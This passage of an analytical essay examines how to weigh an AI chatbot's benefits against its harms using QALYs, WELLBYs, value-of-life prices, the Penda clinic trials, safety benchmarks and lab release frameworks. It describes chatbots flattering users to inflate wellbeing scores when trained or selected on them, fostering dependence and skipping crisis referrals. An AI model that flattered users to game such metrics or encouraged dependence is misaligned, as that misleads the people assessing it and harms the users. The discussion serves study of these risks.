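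Each total depends heavily on one line of the table. The net count of lives saved is positive only because a death at age 30 counts the same as a death at age 80. If a death at age 30 counted a third more, the 30 deaths would cancel out the 40 rescues.

The deaths and rescues together are a net loss of 1,070 QALYs. Measured in QALYs, the chatbot therefore does more good than harm only if relief from mild depression is worth more than 0.107 on the health scale. With the Korean weight for mild depression, 0.551, the chatbot would avert 4,260 DALYs instead of 200.

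The life table matters less. Turner and colleagues note that analysts who study one country often use its own life expectancy. With the original 50 and 10 years, the chatbot would avert 350 DALYs. But a company that publishes such a figure every year should say which table it used. On the web page for *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), WHO warns that its estimates can't be compared with earlier releases because the data and methods have changed.

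### A gain too small to detect

The invented example assumes, for convenience, that the deployment has no effect on about 9.8 million users. A small error in that assumption could erase the total loss of 17,700 WELLBYs. The loss comes to 0.0018 points for each of those users, so an average gain of about 0.002 points would cancel it, for example if one user in 500 rated their life satisfaction 8 instead of 7 for the year.

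No feasible trial could find out whether that happens. Life-satisfaction scores typically differ from the average by about 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 2^2}{0.002^2} \approx 16 \text{ million people}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, here 2. Two such groups would need more than three times as many people as use the product. Asking everybody for a score before the trial, and adjusting for it, would help. If the scores before and after correlated at 0.7, the top of the usual range for answers given close together, each group would need about 8 million people. Over a year the correlation would probably be weaker.

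A trial of a more realistic size would not settle the question. With 100,000 people in each group, many times more than took part in the French trial of personal conversations with AI, the estimate would still be uncertain by about 0.018 points either way. Across 9.8 million users, that is an uncertainty of about 170,000 WELLBYs either way, nearly ten times the total the trial is meant to measure.

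The heavy users' loss of 0.1 points is much easier to detect, because it requires only about 6,300 of them in each group. A WELLBY total that includes only detected effects is therefore biased. It includes changes concentrated in a small group but omits small changes spread over millions, whether they are gains or losses. In this deployment, the bias makes the chatbot look worse, but it would make a product look better if that product helped a few people a lot and made everyone else slightly more distracted.

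Leaving out the small everyday effect amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess. Someone who thinks small benefits should never outweigh deaths can leave it out on principle, but anyone who adds up benefits and harms as the WELLBY does has to report a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

### Where the neutral point lies

A death at 30 costs 350 WELLBYs in the table, as much as the annual loss of 3,500 heavy users. That exchange rate depends on the neutral point. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the usual formula for the WELLBYs gained by saving a life, here with *r* for the discount rate:

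$$W = \sum_{t} (S_t - N)(1 - r)^t + G \times R$$

*S* is the person's life satisfaction in each added year, *N* is the neutral point, *R* is the number of close relatives and friends, and *G* is the grief each of them is spared. Ignoring grief and discounting, the same 30 added years at a satisfaction of 7 are worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

Surveys have not settled the value. Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05.

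| Question | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Time trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
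| Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Where do satisfied and dissatisfied balance? | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| What is the lowest acceptable level for living another year? | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, but the questions differ so much that the average is hard to interpret. Answers to the six questions that mention death or life's worth directly, or trade off length of life, average about 1.9. The other two seem to be about what makes a life satisfactory, which is a higher standard than being better than death. Most of the samples are tiny, and several of the surveys are unpublished.

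Both obvious choices for the neutral point face objections. A neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, fits the idea that someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied has a wellbeing of zero. But many people rate their lives below 5, and the formula would then count keeping them alive as a harm. A neutral point of 0 avoids this but implies that no life can be bad for the person living it, not even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant regard any number in between as somewhat arbitrary, because no theory supports it.

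They suggest that the neutral point may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the neutral point is where someone is neither happy nor unhappy, plausibly 5 on a happiness scale. If it is a person's own judgment of their life, people may be entitled to decide for themselves when life stops being worth continuing. The two views need not conflict, since people may expect a life they rate at 2 for satisfaction to be neither happy nor unhappy on average.

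For the invented deployment, the neutral point changes the size of the loss without changing its direction:

$$\text{total} = -1{,}100 \times (7 - N) + 10{,}000 - 20{,}000$$

The total is −17,700 WELLBYs for a neutral point of 0, about −14,600 for the average of 2.82, and −12,200 for 5. It is negative for every neutral point on the scale because the heavy users lose more than the people with depression gain, even without counting deaths.

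If the heavy users lost 0.03 points each instead of 0.1, the total would be −1,500 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 2 and +1,800 with a neutral point of 5. Across the whole range of published estimates, the choice of neutral point determines whether the total is positive or negative only if the heavy users' loss is between about 0.015 and 0.045 points. A real chatbot's effect could easily fall in that narrow range, and researchers would struggle to measure it precisely enough to tell.

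A high neutral point is more dangerous when the people who die were unhappy. If the 30 had rated their lives at 4 and the neutral point were 5, their deaths would add 1,500 WELLBYs to the chatbot's total. Negative health weights have the same flaw, and the same partial remedy applies, which is to use the satisfaction people would have had over the rest of their lives. Dupret and Plant also recommend showing how the result changes with different neutral points, which is easy and would expose such cases.

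The table leaves out grief. If each death lowers the life satisfaction of five people by one point for two years, the loss from grief is 10 WELLBYs per death, compared with 350 for a young person's death itself. Ten fewer deaths would improve the total by only 100. The net effect on grief may even be zero or negative, because families probably grieve longer for a 30-year-old, and preventing a death at 80 only postpones the grief by ten years.

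### Age and discounting

In the 2019 life table, a death at 20 counts 5.3 times as much as a death at 80. Madden stresses that this is a different way of measuring mortality, not an ethical weight. But the number has the effect of an ethical weight when someone uses it to decide whether to release a product. Turner and colleagues report the concern that QALYs may discriminate against older people, who have fewer of them left to gain.

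People who object to this can count every death equally, in which case the invented chatbot saves ten lives. But those who think a 30-year-old loses more by dying than an 80-year-old does, and who put the difference above a third, will conclude that the chatbot's overall effect on mortality is harmful. Nearly everyone who accepts any adjustment for age would accept one that large.

Early versions of the DALY weighted years of life by the age at which people lived them. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped these age weights in its 2010 round, along with discounting, which counts future years for less than present ones. Economists who evaluate health programmes often still discount, so two DALY totals for the same product may differ for that reason alone.

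HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains the British government's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year as the sum of three parts: 0.5% for society's impatience, 1% for the chance that a catastrophe prevents the benefit, and 2% because people will be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them. The last part doesn't apply to health, since an extra year of life is not worth less to a richer person. The Treasury therefore discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, falling to about 1.3% after 30 years.

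At that rate, 50 future years are worth about 35 present ones, and 10 years are worth about 9. Discounting therefore reduces the weight of the deaths caused by the chatbot by nearly a third and the weight of the rescues by about a tenth. The relief from depression keeps its full value because it occurs within the first year.

| Discount rate | Life-years | QALYs | DALYs averted | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
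| None | −1,100 | +430 | +200 | −17,700 |
| Treasury health rate (1.5%) | −690 | +810 | +740 | −14,800 |
| Treasury standard rate (3.5%) | −380 | +1,090 | +1,110 | −12,600 |

Discounting does not change the sign of any total. The discount rate would have to reach about 15% a year for the chatbot to break even on life-years, and no government uses a rate close to that. Discounting has more effect on the margin: at 1.5%, the QALY surplus nearly doubles, so relief from depression needs to be worth only 0.07 on the health scale, instead of 0.107, for the chatbot to come out ahead.

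Impatience is the weakest of the three reasons. The Treasury's guidance cites the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change, which found it ethically indefensible to use impatience to justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. A young person's death is different because the lost years belong to one person. But that person did not choose to give them up, and the relief weighed against those years goes to someone else.

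### What a QALY or a WELLBY costs

Money values let a company compare totals in different units with each other and with the cost of making a chatbot safer. Multiplying the invented deployment's totals by the prices that governments and economists use gives results that differ by a factor of hundreds.

| Price | Applied to | Value of the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY | +430 QALYs | +£11 million to +£15 million |
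| £10,000 to £16,000 per WELLBY | −17,700 WELLBYs | −£177 million to −£283 million |
| $13.7 million per life | +10 lives | +$137 million |
| The same price spread over 40 years of life | −1,100 life-years | −$377 million |
| $98 per user per month | 10 million users | +$11.8 billion |

NICE's threshold for medicines in England was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until NICE raised it this year. This was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Ministers are also taking a limited power to set the range themselves, and the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* acknowledges concerns about political interference. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and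 test.

A price per QALY can't turn a gain into a loss, but it does affect how much safety is worth buying. A safeguard that prevented ten of the 30 deaths would save 450 QALYs, worth between £11 million and £16 million at the standard rate and between £45 million and £135 million at the rate for ultra-rare diseases. A company whose safeguard cost £30 million could justify or reject it by choosing which NICE rate to cite. Both ranges were meant for deciding what a health service with a limited budget should pay for treatment, and a company that causes a death is in a different position from a health service that cannot afford to prevent one.

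HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends £13,000 per WELLBY. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The low end comes from the Treasury's value for a QALY and the high end from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The CEP's £15,920 is probably the £13,000 adjusted for inflation. The guidance dates from 2021. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update it, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the existing version, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

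Deriving the price of a WELLBY from the price of a QALY again depends on the neutral point. If people in full health rate their lives at 8 and the neutral point is 2 (the figure the Treasury's wider guidance cites), a year of full health is worth 6 WELLBYs. A price of £10,000 per WELLBY then implies £60,000 per QALY, about twice what NICE will pay. If the neutral point is 5, the same year is worth only 3 WELLBYs, so £60,000 per QALY implies £20,000 per WELLBY.

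Raising the neutral point therefore makes the invented chatbot look better in WELLBYs but worse in pounds. When the neutral point rises from 2 to 5, the total in WELLBYs goes from −15,500 to −12,200. The total in pounds goes from −£155 million to −£244 million, because the pound value of the heavy users' loss doubles. An assessor who changes the neutral point in one place but not the other will get an answer that matches neither assumption.

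### What a life costs

US agencies price deaths with the value of a statistical life, which they base on the money people accept for small risks. If workers want an extra $137 a year to take a job with an additional one-in-100,000 chance of death, then 100,000 of them together receive $13.7 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024. This method suits a chatbot in one respect, because each user also faces a small risk. The 30 deaths are a risk of three in a million per user, which comes to about $41 per user a year at that price, and the 40 prevented deaths are worth about $55.

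The method also avoids the assumption, built into QALYs, that one extra year for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two years or none. Turner and colleagues report that studies of such gambles consistently find that people don't value the two equally. If people dislike gambling with their lives, a QALY total will understate harms that take 50 years from a very few users. Prices based on risky jobs already reflect how people feel about the risk, at least for the workers who chose those jobs.

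The chatbot's estimated value depends on whether the price of a death takes age into account. If every death has the same price, the chatbot has a net benefit of $137 million. Spreading that price over the 40 or so years an average adult has left makes each year worth about $340,000, and the chatbot then has a net loss of $377 million. Both methods start from the same studies of wages, yet no other choice among the official prices reverses the result so completely.

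Even a modest adjustment for age can turn the chatbot's net benefit into a loss. In 2003, after a public outcry, the Environmental Protection Agency abandoned an alternative calculation for air pollution that valued people over 70 at 37% less than others. With that discount, the 40 rescues would count as about 25, fewer than the 30 deaths, and the chatbot would have a net loss of about $66 million. So an agency that values every death equally for political reasons and an economist who values years of life would disagree about whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

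### What users would want for giving it up

Another approach asks users what the product is worth to them instead of measuring outcomes. Researchers offer people money to go without it for a month, and make some of the offers real so that nobody gains by exaggerating. The lowest sum a person will take is called their willingness to accept. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users would want $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the figure may now be higher.

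At $98 a month, ten million users would value a year of the chatbot at about $11.8 billion. About 860 deaths, at $13.7 million each, would outweigh that. Users who knew about the three-in-a-million risk of death would have little reason to change their answers, since the risk is valued at only $41 per user and a year of use at $1,176. Even a much lower valuation of the chatbot would reverse the WELLBY result, because the loss of £230 million at the Treasury's central price is only about £2 per user per month.

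Willingness to accept captures benefits that may not show up in a life-satisfaction score, such as a saved afternoon, a finished spreadsheet or an enjoyable conversation. It also needs no health weights or neutral point. Because most people use chatbots without paying, sales figures would miss nearly all of this value.

Asking people how much money they would accept to give up an AI product measures the value they expect from it, and they may be wrong. If a chatbot falsely reassures someone about a lump, they will value the chatbot highly until they are diagnosed. The method also gives more influence to richer users, who can turn down sums that poorer users would take, and it leaves out people who are harmed without being users. Part of the sum people ask for may reflect the inconvenience of changing habits, or the fear of falling behind colleagues who still have AI.

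The price people put on AI can differ from its effect on them. In the experiment where people were paid to stop using AI for two weeks, participants accepted $40 a week, so they evidently thought AI was worth something, but those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others. In the invented deployment, the 200,000 heavy users would probably ask for the most money to stop, so the method would credit the chatbot with its largest benefits among people who had become less satisfied with their lives.

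## Whether the instruments detect what AI does to people

Unlike the invented deployment, a real chatbot doesn't come with a list of its effects. They count toward a total only if an instrument, such as a death register, a health questionnaire or a life-satisfaction survey, detects them. These instruments are older than chatbots, and their designers had illness, injury and unhappiness in mind. Many of the effects people worry about with AI are slower and less obvious, such as dependence, false beliefs, loss of skill or independent judgement, and friendships that lapse because a chatbot takes up the time.

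*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 papers. The 32 that made general arguments named 22 kinds of risk and harm, from emotional dependence to the sudden shutdown of a service that someone relies on. The review found that the frequency and severity of most of these remain unclear. It left out papers about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

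### Which instrument would notice, and when

Someone who depends on a chatbot may feel fine as long as it works, and may even rate their life higher than before. EQ-5D would register the dependence only if it interfered with the person's usual activities or made them anxious or depressed. A survey may not detect the harm until the person loses access. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of a companion app called Soulmate, who compared its shutdown to the death of a loved one.

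Researchers adapted many AI dependence questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and no one has properly checked them against clinical assessments. Some don't distinguish needing a chatbot for work from being emotionally attached to it. One survey in the review found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, which suggests its scale also picks up ordinary use.

False beliefs are harder for surveys to detect, because people who hold them think they are true. If a chatbot convinces a man that he has discovered a new law of physics, he may report that his life has never been better. Health measures would register the belief only if it led to illness. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback loops in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's belief and the user's next messages shape the chatbot's replies.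 Researchers can detect ordinary false beliefs by asking users and a comparison group questions with known answers.

A loss of skill shows up only when people work without the AI, since they may perform better than ever with its help. Diel and colleagues consider the evidence for this harm the strongest of any they reviewed, because a few experiments found that people did worse on later tasks after handing earlier ones to a chatbot. Results for critical thinking conflict, and nobody has tested the long-term effects. A student who relied on AI might fail a professional exam years later and become less satisfied with life, but by then few people would connect this to the AI.

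If AI displaces friendships, life satisfaction should eventually fall, though perhaps only when the person needs a friend. Loneliness scales and records of time spent with others change sooner. In the French trial of daily personal conversations with AI, participants were eating more meals alone within 28 days. None of these instruments measures the effect on the friends, whom nobody surveyed.

| Effect | What would detect it | When | What would probably miss it |
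|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Watching what happens when people lose or give up access | When access stops | Life satisfaction while the product works |
| False beliefs | Questions with known answers | Soon after use | Life satisfaction, and health measures unless illness follows |
| Loss of skill or judgement | Tests taken without AI | Weeks to years | Performance with AI |
| Displaced friendships | Loneliness scales, time-use diaries, friends' own answers | Weeks to months | Health questionnaires |

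A mortality count misses all four except in the rare cases that end in a death.

Even a suitable instrument can produce a misleading result if researchers stop measuring too early. Suppose a companion chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points in the first year and lowers it by 0.1 points in each of the next four, because users have lost touch with friends. Each user loses 0.2 WELLBYs over five years, but a one-year trial would show a gain of 0.2.

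### When the product changes the answer

Self-report has a special weakness when the product under test talks to the person who fills in the survey, because flattery can raise a life-satisfaction score without improving the person's life. The effect on the score therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta S = \Delta W + \Delta F$$

Here Δ*W* is the real change in wellbeing and Δ*F* is the change in how people answer. A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of their sum but can't separate them.

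The problem becomes worse when a company uses the score to choose between models. Suppose it tests many versions in trials large enough to make chance errors negligible, and the two parts vary independently from version to version, each following a bell curve. On average, the share of a version's advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_F^2}$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of the two parts. If real effects vary by 0.02 points and answering effects by 0.04, only a fifth of the advantage is real. The best of 100 versions would score about 0.11 points above average, but users' lives would be only about 0.02 points better. If the versions that flatter most also tend to do the most damage, the top-scoring version could leave people worse off than an average one.

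Training a model directly on the score would exploit the weakness far more thoroughly than choosing among 100 versions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) applies the law to fixed sets of safety prompts, which become less useful for testing models once developers have trained on them.

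It would help if someone other than the chatbot asked the questions, and relatives could say how the person seems to be doing. A company can also set aside some outcomes and never use them for training or selection. For example, life-satisfaction scores predict whether people later leave a job or a partner, so if training raised users' scores but they left jobs and partners as often as before, the higher scores would be suspect.

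### Fewer errors at the Penda clinics

Stand-in measures such as error rates don't depend on how users feel, but they are useful only if they track the outcome that matters. The most informative test so far comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can reject the advice.

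*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who rated the visits from the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

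*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) used a patient outcome, treatment failure, as its main measure. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool. Researchers telephoned patients three and 14 days after their visits. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

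| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, probably because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and the others saw 24, while at another the figures were 90 and 585.

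Care again looked better in the written records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the treatment plan more highly were 71% greater with the tool. But clinical officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The tool's advice could also help only if officers acted on it. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%.

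### Why the two Penda results are compatible

The 2025 study found one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about seven in 100. This was a 13% reduction, so about 55 visits in 100 must have contained such an error without the tool. Only about two patients in 100 in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of the errors did no harm that showed up within two weeks.

If the failure rate falls in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction in errors would lower it from 2% to 1.74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial would need about 64,000 patients in each group, allowing for each officer seeing many patients. The Penda trial had fewer than 5,000 in each because its designers had planned to detect a halving of the failure rate. It therefore can't show whether the error rate is a good stand-in measure.

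The choice of outcome matters as well as the size of the trial. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. If the child had gone home undiagnosed, a phone call 14 days later might not have revealed anything wrong.

Rare cases like this could account for most of the tool's effect in QALYs. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If a typical failure means two weeks at a health weight 0.2 lower, the gain is about 0.04 QALYs per 1,000 patients. Saving one infant who would otherwise lose 50 QALYs would match the gain from treating 1.3 million patients, or about three years of visits at Penda. One such death caused by the tool would cancel that gain. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world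 primary care trial* (2026) and the trial paper both describe the tool as safe, but the paper also warns that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm.

The Penda studies also contain a possible measure of skill. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's initial response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But missing vital signs also trigger red alerts, so some clinicians may only have learned to record them. Testing the same clinicians without the tool would help to show whether their skill had improved.

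### Potential harm in medical advice

Other stand-in measures don't involve patients. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model's advice can then be wrong because it includes a harmful action or omits a necessary one.

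Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so by this measure even the worst model was better than no advice.

These percentages measure potential harm, not injury. If a model forgets to recommend a blood test but the doctor orders it anyway, the patient loses nothing. At Penda, treatment errors were more than 20 times as common as treatment failures. AI should also be compared with what the doctor would have done without it, since doctors usually would have done something. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 US doctors, who wrote better plans with AI than without it, though many AI systems still scored higher on their own. The doctors were writing plans for past cases, so this part of the study also measured potential harm.

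In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter objects to a similar gap in research on chatbots for patients. Most of the trials Reiter found used people pretending to be patients, who care less about the answer than real patients do and may lack real patients' knowledge and preconceptions.

### Test prompts and real conversations

In a rare comparison of tests with real use, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Simulations*) put the mental-health chatbot Ash through four published sets of safety tests and then audited 20,000 real conversations. On one set of 30 questions related to suicide, Ash's failure rate was 11.27%. In the real conversations, the researchers found no case in which someone at risk of suicide failed to receive crisis resources. They found three such failures involving self-harm, or 0.015% of all the conversations audited. Most of the researchers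 work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the tests exaggerate the danger 750-fold. In the tests, a failure was a direct answer to the question, while in real use it meant that someone at risk had not been shown a source of help, such as a crisis line. All but one of Ash's roughly 340 direct answers in the tests were to questions that clinicians had rated as medium, low or very low risk. The medium category includes requests for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, which a good chatbot might well answer directly.

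The denominators differ as well. Most real conversations have nothing to do with suicide or self-harm, and the three failures are 0.38% of the 800 that an AI judge flagged as possibly related. The tests also left out a separate safety system that monitors real conversations and displays crisis resources when it detects a risk.

The real-use figure is probably too low. Clinicians read only the conversations that the AI judge had flagged and the safety system had missed, so they never saw cases that both overlooked. The audit also counted a conversation as a success whenever the safety system displayed its banner, whatever the chatbot said afterward.

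Offering crisis resources is itself a stand-in measure, and Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply mentions a hotline. In one of the three failures, the chatbot gave no crisis number, but the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had passed. That comment may be accurate, or it may partly reflect fondness for the chatbot. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer people to help. To know how much that matters, researchers would have to find out how many people use the help they are offered and what happens to them.

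### What ImpactBench measures

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest attempt to test for the slower effects of AI. Each of its 809 criteria covers one behaviour, labelled beneficial or harmful, such as recommending professional mental health support or making value judgements on the user's behalf. For each criterion, an AI model plays the user in six scenarios, three as a teenager and three as an adult, and another model judges the conversation. Testing ten models this way produces 48,540 conversations.

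The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's thinking, 16.3% of the time. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking 1.7% of the time.

These results suggest ways chatbots might cause dependence or loss of skill, but they don't show that either has happened. MIT Media Lab describes the criteria as proxies for behaviour whose link to real outcomes is still untested. Most of the simulated users put the model under heavy pressure, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The labels also build in an assumption about what users would have without the chatbot. For example, ImpactBench treats a diagnosis without a clinician's oversight as harmful, which makes more sense for someone who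 could see a doctor tomorrow than for someone who has no doctor.

Using AI judges adds another source of error. ImpactBench's experts agreed with its judge in 80.5% of assessments. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the outside experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across criteria. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different AI judges' agreement with one another was only 0.042 on the same scale, although each judge was consistent with itself. In the 2025 Penda study, AI raters found 22% fewer treatment errors, while physicians found 13% fewer.

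### What validation would require

A stand-in measure is good enough for comparing AI systems if a change in the measure reliably predicts a change in the outcome. Checking this takes several randomised comparisons, each of which records both:

$$\Delta Y_j = \alpha + \beta \, \Delta S_j + e_j$$

Here Δ*S* is the effect on the stand-in measure in comparison *j*, Δ*Y* is the effect on the outcome, and *e* is the part of Δ*Y* that the measure does not predict. A useful measure has a β clearly different from zero and small errors. It should also have an α close to zero, since a new model that does not change the measure should not change the outcome.

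Penda gives one rough point for such a graph. If the tool reduced treatment errors by as much in the trial as in the earlier study, about seven visits in 100, and prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, β is about 0.07, or seven fewer failures for every 100 errors avoided. From the uncertainty in the trial's result alone, the range runs from 18 fewer failures to one more. One point can't show whether the relationship holds for other tools. Developers could add points quickly, because they often compare versions of a model on randomly chosen users and would only need to follow up some of them.

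For chatbots, Morrin proposes measuring people soon after a conversation: how certain they are of a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to keep talking, and how they sleep that night. Researchers would also track how these measures change over many conversations, because harm may build up over hundreds of messages even if no single reply looks dangerous. Transcripts alone are not enough, since two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin therefore suggests that users donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, with strict protection for both.

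Each of the slower effects needs its own check. A dependence scale should predict who struggles when asked to stop using AI for two weeks, and it should agree with clinicians' assessments. Researchers should use skill tests to compare people who have used AI with people who have used older tools, such as calculators or search engines, as Diel and colleagues recommend. A measure of displaced friendship should match what the friends report.

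Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Reiter notes that many countries require reports of harm from medicines and medical devices but have no equivalent for chatbots, and suggests legally requiring vendors to report safety problems. Such reports could show researchers which questions are missing from their surveys.

A measure's validation can also go out of date as models change. The Penda trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and more capable models were available by the time the results appeared. If a newer model makes fewer but more serious mistakes, an error rate that once predicted patients' outcomes may no longer do so.

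## Which measure suits which release decision

No major AI company has published a QALY or WELLBY total to justify releasing a model. Companies instead publish limits that concern catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, rather than the everyday effects that trials and surveys measure.

### What the laboratories' limits cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous things a model might be able to do and the precautions the company will take before releasing a model that can do them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the frameworks' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The table gives the lowest limit they found for each company.

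| Company | Biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important software flaws |
| Anthropic (February and April 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical knowledge in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None, since Anthropic dropped the category |
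| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

A model that crosses a limit can still be released. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the company's "High" level can be released only after safeguards have reduced the risks enough. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

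None of these limits includes a term for benefits. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. According to the framework, staff estimate the probability and scale of the harm that would remain after safeguards, and the company does not deploy a model if that risk is above an acceptable level. A model that could speed up cancer research therefore faces the same limit as one that writes better adverts. OpenAI is applying the no-offsetting view here, but only to catastrophes. Below the limit, it can release a model for any reason, and it presumably weighs benefits as an ordinary business judgment.

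The limits depend on baselines. Google DeepMind's limit for cyber attacks compares a model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's limit for biology compares it with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also allows its baseline to move. According to Fortune (2025), it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, although it had previously refused to release anything above medium risk. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each release looks harmless compared with the one before it, and the total risk keeps rising.

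The frameworks hardly cover harm to ordinary users. OpenAI's 2026 document has a category for harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI calls its approach to the category exploratory. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person into seeing fewer friends would not come near any of the frameworks' limits. OpenAI handles such risks elsewhere. In October 2025, for example, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

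### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues describe both laws as covering risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident.

These numbers do not determine whether a company may release a model. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for failing to meet a common standard.

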